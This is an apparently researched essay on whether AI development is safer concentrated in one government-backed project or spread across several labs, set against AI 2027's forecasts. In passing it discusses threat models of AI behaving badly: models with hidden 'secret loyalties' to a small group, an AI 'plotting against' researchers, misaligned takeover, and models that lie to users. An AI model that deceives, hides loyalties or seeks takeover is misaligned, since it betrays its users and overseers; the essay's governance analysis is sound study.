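| Mid-2026 | China pools its leading labs' research and starts concentrating new chips at one secure site | Chinese labs still compete |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon quietly starts hiring OpenBrain | The Pentagon is fighting Anthropic in court |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's weights, and soldiers and intelligence staff join its security team | No publicly known theft of this kind |
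| May 2027 | OpenBrain's researchers need security clearances | The NSA is considering them for work on cryptography |
| October 2027 | A leak reveals that a model may be disloyal, and officials join executives on a committee that oversees the company | The July break-in became public, but no such committee followed |

In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee slows down and the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the frontier projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The government gets its influence from contracts, guards and seats on a committee, so it doesn't have to find trillions of dollars.

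The forecasters have changed their dates twice since then. In late 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier model had. This autumn they returned to 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, the same year as in the scenario, so the scenario's technology forecasts look good again.

AI 2027 has a mixed record on politics. Officials became involved earlier than it predicted, but in a less orderly way. They treated one leading lab as an enemy before they treated it as a partner. The frightening leak came more than a year early and did not lead to a government takeover. The biggest difference is that the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, has a clear lead. In reality, a president who wanted to pool the country's chips would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the company he passed over would have the money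 and the motive to fight him in court.

### How likely is a takeover?

There is perhaps a 35% chance that before 2030 an AI system, or a theft from a lab, causes harm serious enough for Congress to pass almost anything the president asks for. Even then, the government would have cheaper and quicker options than a takeover, such as stopping releases, posting guards or requiring licences, so the chance that it would buy a leading lab or put officials in charge of its research is perhaps 15%. Without such an emergency, the chance is more like 1%. A rough estimate of the overall chance of a takeover is therefore 0.35 × 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.01, or about 6%.

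The 15% is the weakest of these guesses because it depends on the labs continuing to cooperate, as they did over cryptography. If a lab defied the government during a real emergency, 50% might be a better figure, because most of the government's less drastic options would require the lab's consent. But the lab would also have to be one that officials had left alone until then, and there may be no such lab after 2026.

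## Would one project be safer than several?

A government takeover would be much easier if the lab's founders and researchers, who could otherwise resist it, thought it would make AI safer. Officials who thought competition between labs was dangerous might also want to merge them without waiting for an emergency. The forecast therefore depends partly on what these people believe about safety, whether or not they are right.

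Such beliefs shaped the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that the leading labs have begun to see themselves as governors of the technology as well as its builders. People often decide that the safest arrangement is one that gives them more influence, so their sincerity is only weak evidence that they are right.

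Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They consider merging all the Western projects, which in practice means the American ones, or shutting down every project except the leader. Strictly regulated labs still count as several projects if more than one pretrains its own models.

### Racing at home and with China

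A lab that fears losing to a rival has less time for safety tests. Having only one American project would mostly remove the fear of domestic rivals, though teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson expect only a modest benefit, because a regulator could also slow several labs at once. Competition can also improve safety by giving labs reason to look for faults in one another's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

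The size of the lead matters more between the United States and China, because no regulator can slow both countries. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and gains another six by pooling its chips (both figures are invented). It could then pause for a year and still be three months ahead. But if China also gained six months by pooling its chips, the American lead would return to nine months, and both countries would reach the dangerous stage sooner.

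Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond, perhaps also by stealing more or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. American leaders who had created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the forum version of the essay, suggested that a government might centralise for safety instead. One of the authors thought this much less likely, and the administration has since talked of a race, which supports that view.

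Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says that Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and by imitating American models on a large scale. Pooling chips in one project would not stop either practice.

A project that included both countries would do more to end the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing takes time and money from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), developers in a single global project could slow down without fear of being overtaken. But such a project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation between governments, and it could become powerful relative to any single member.

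### Who would hold the power

The main objection to a single project is that it would be far more powerful than any one of several competing projects. Labs with competitors have to sell good models at reasonable prices, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A project without competitors could keep its best models for itself. It would also escape the scrutiny of rival researchers, who are among the few people able to recognise misconduct in a frontier lab.

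In the worst case, someone could use the project to seize power. A small group inside it might train its AI to have a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve that group. With several labs, outsiders could use another lab's AI to look for secret loyalties. The government would be a weaker check on a single project because the two would work so closely together. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that automation may also make the project easier to seize.

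Good rules could spread some of this power by requiring the project to let many companies sell access to its models, to publish its risk assessments and to stay out of politics. But a lab with competitors has to sell access to stay in business, whereas a monopoly would do so only while its rules required it. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power.

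80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends sharing AI capabilities widely to make power grabs harder, but warns that wide access also carries risks. One forum reader pointed out that nobody wants more people to have weapons of mass destruction. One of the essay's authors agreed, but hoped that regulation could restrict the most dangerous abilities without limiting the number of labs.

### Protection against theft

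A single project would give spies fewer systems to attack and would probably get the government's best protection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ranks a national project as the most secure, followed by one shared by allies and then a company. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but they think China would try harder to steal them, and perhaps start earlier. A very large project might also employ more people than the labs it replaced, and any of them could be a spy.

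A reader of the forum version illustrated the danger of having several targets. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If they have a 33% chance against each of three labs, their chance of stealing from at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. Each lab would have to cut the spies' chance to about 21% to match the single project's risk.

An author replied that several labs need only be secure enough, and expected that the government could protect two to five of them to a very high standard. The reader's calculation also assumes that the labs' defences fail independently, which they wouldn't if all three used the same flawed software. The risk of theft is still a reason to prefer one project, but guarding three labs would cost the government far less than buying them.

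### Speed, and the power to stop

Pooling chips would speed up a single project, while bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas would slow it down. Xavier O'Rourke, another commenter, expected it to be slower overall. A lab makes thousands of small decisions about hiring, code and experiments, so a badly run lab with ten times the budget might still make less progress than a well-run one. When several labs compete, the best-run one can take the lead. Hadshar tentatively agreed with him, but said a large enough increase in compute could change her mind.

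However, a monopoly could have more money to spend on chips, because it could charge much more for its AI and pay its researchers less.

Some readers wanted a single project because it would be slow, leaving more time to solve alignment. One author replied that bureaucracy also slows safety work and makes it less competent. A deliberate pause would be more useful than general slowness. If researchers saw signs that an AI was plotting against them, a single project could stop to investigate without losing ground to a domestic rival, and fewer people would have to agree. A government with strong powers over several labs could order the same pause, but it would have to notice the problem in time.

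### One bad lab or one good one

Another argument for a single project is that each additional lab building very powerful AI adds its own risk of building something misaligned. If each lab has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5% with one lab, 14% with three and 26% with six. Hadshar and Davidson left this argument out of their essay because they thought it would complicate matters too much, but a reader raised it.

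Davidson replied that one good lab could also make the others safer. It might find a reliable way to align AI, or produce clear evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous AI. It might also show that safe development can be profitable, which would leave the other labs without an excuse not to do the same.

If five labs each have an independent 40% chance of solving alignment, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a 99% chance that at least one fails. Five labs are therefore safer than one if a single success can protect everybody, but more dangerous if a single failure can destroy everybody.

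The reader thought destruction would be easier than protection, and doubted that a lab would give competitors a valuable method. Davidson expected the good lab to matter more for the next few years, but accepted that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world. If he is right, the safest number of projects may fall as AI improves. Labs that train their models in similar ways will also tend to succeed or fail together, so their number matters less.

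### How sure are Hadshar and Davidson?

They conclude that centralising is probably worse, because the danger from concentrated power outweighs the benefits, which they consider small. They are much more confident that the question is hard, and they say no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

Their answer depends partly on how likely they think an AI takeover is, and they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut the takeover risk by a quarter but add three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 8% should then think a single project is more dangerous overall, since it removes only two points of that risk, while someone who puts it at 40% should think it is safer, since it removes ten. But even someone who thinks a takeover is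 likely can't assume a single project would reduce the risk, because it might intensify the race with China and so make a takeover more likely.

They could also be wrong about governments. Regulators may fail to slow several labs or to protect more than one from spies. But an incompetent government would do badly at either running one project or regulating several. In a later exchange on the forum, a defender of the essay still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

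If the US government set up a single project in 2027, there is perhaps a 60% chance that it would be more dangerous than three or four labs under enforceable rules. But today's rules are mostly voluntary or secret, and the odds that a single project would be more dangerous than the labs as they are now look about even.

### How to govern a dominant project

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt compares a dominant AI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that gives its owner power over everyone else. He describes only the dangers because people who want such power already have plenty of reasons to think about the benefits.

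Cotton-Barratt thinks power corrupts mainly by protecting people from ordinary social pressure. Most people behave well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Someone powerful enough no longer depends on those rewards, and hears less honest criticism. Positions of power also attract people who are willing to do wrong to get them. He expects the same to happen to organisations.

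He therefore wants a dominant project to have strong checks and balances, and good incentives for both the project and the people in it. He thinks it may be especially important that no one person can decide who else holds power. This is difficult in the American government because the president can dismiss the heads of executive departments, so a project inside the Department of Energy would answer to people whose jobs depended on him. The safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help only if the president couldn't easily dismiss its members. She would also let technical staff raise safety objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve each objection.

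Supporters of a single project can argue that it would give Congress, the courts and journalists one organisation to hold to account. Outside investigators now have to negotiate separately with each lab for access. But Congress could give inspectors the same rights at every lab, and the inspectors could then compare their findings across labs.

Cotton-Barratt thinks even three dominant projects could be considerably safer than one. Each could punish misconduct by the others, and they would compete to sell AI to outsiders, who would then be harder to exploit. These benefits would disappear if the three colluded.

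### One project trains, several companies sell

A compromise would separate training the most powerful models from selling them. In the version that a comment on the forum describes in most detail, one closely monitored project would be allowed only to do the largest pretraining runs, test the models for catastrophic risks, and do the further training those tests required, including making agents that can do AI research. More than five companies would adapt the project's models and compete to sell them.

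If a single project pretrained models for Western companies to adapt, the race between Western labs to pretrain bigger models would end, though the race with China would not. The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or spend the profits on lobbying. The weights could stay in one place if the companies adapted the models on the project's own servers, but if each company got a copy, spies would have at least seven targets.

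The companies would offer different products, but one team would choose the basic design behind all of them. Outsiders could look for faults in the models, which is an advantage over a closed monopoly, but any fault they missed would probably be in every company's product. There would also be only one attempt at aligning the original model.

The project would still be very powerful, because it would have the newest model and the AIs that do research. Once research no longer needed people, it could move far ahead of the companies. It could also favour one company by giving it access first. Even according to the comment, nobody has yet shown that such limits would hold.

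Changes in training have also made it harder to separate the project's work from the companies'. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Letting the companies do as much of it as they liked would restart the race at the frontier, while reserving it for the project by law would leave them with much less to add.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a narrower monopoly. Only an international project could do very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic abilities such as engineering pathogens. Companies could do everything else, and inspectors would watch the few that could afford such large runs. A reader asked how anyone would define the AI that companies couldn't build. That has become harder since Claude began to lead about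 a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, because Claude does much of that work with the programming skills that customers pay for, so a strict definition could ban the company's main product.

Under the first plan, Anthropic and OpenAI could survive by selling someone else's model. But they would no longer decide how to build frontier AI, so the project would have replaced them as developers.

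### Has competition made the labs more careful?

Nobody can observe how the same labs would behave without competitors, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly examples. Some are encouraging. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the faults they found. When xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, researchers from both companies publicly criticised xAI, which published one the next month. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic more recently reversed a decision after researchers criticised the company for changing a model's behaviour without telling users.

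Promises that could make a lab fall behind its competitors have been less durable. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

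The labs also didn't all adopt the strictest rules. Hastings-Woodhouse found that in 2025 OpenAI's policy called for new safety tests each time a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, while Anthropic's required a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. Customers don't always reward care either. One participant in the forum debate said that he and many others had switched to more capable models even though those models lied more.

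In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one expert expects AI companies to cut corners under competition, as car and chemical companies have done. Another thinks they will try hard to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident, because the backlash would hurt them. That expert suggests that the labs jointly own an insurance company to police them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also recommends that labs work together on safety research without merging.

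Competition seems to help with faults that customers or rivals can see, but to do harm when a lab would have to stop work to be careful. Anthropic's recent training delay is an exception, though the delay was short. If a model turned out to be dangerous, stopping would matter more than publishing a better safety report, so having several labs without enforceable rules looks riskier than the encouraging examples suggest.

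### What depends on the number, and what on who governs

Only a few of these considerations depend directly on the number of projects. A single project has no domestic rival that could overtake it during a pause, and it makes only one attempt at alignment. However well it is managed, nobody else in the country has a comparable model to check its work.

Whether a pause happens depends on who can order one and what they want. China's reaction depends on what it thinks the project is for, and the public's access to AI depends on the rules for selling it. One commenter in 2024 refused to support an American project because he expected Trump to appoint someone who would ignore the dangers. He thought a project that shared control with allies might be safer, but doubted Trump would agree to it.

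Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI advances so quickly that it becomes, in effect, a world government. A private company is less likely than a state project to get that far, because its own government could step in. But if a company did get that far, its chief executive or largest shareholders might rule everyone else. Forethought would therefore prefer a coalition of democracies in this case, under a temporary agreement that members would have to renegotiate. It worries most about a single ruler because moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while including all 8 billion would multiply it by only another 80. These ratios are little guide to how well the coalition would treat the people it left out.

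One reason to keep several labs for now is that officials can still merge them later, unless one causes a catastrophe first. A single project, however, would be hard to divide once AIs did the research and a few people controlled all the weights and chips.
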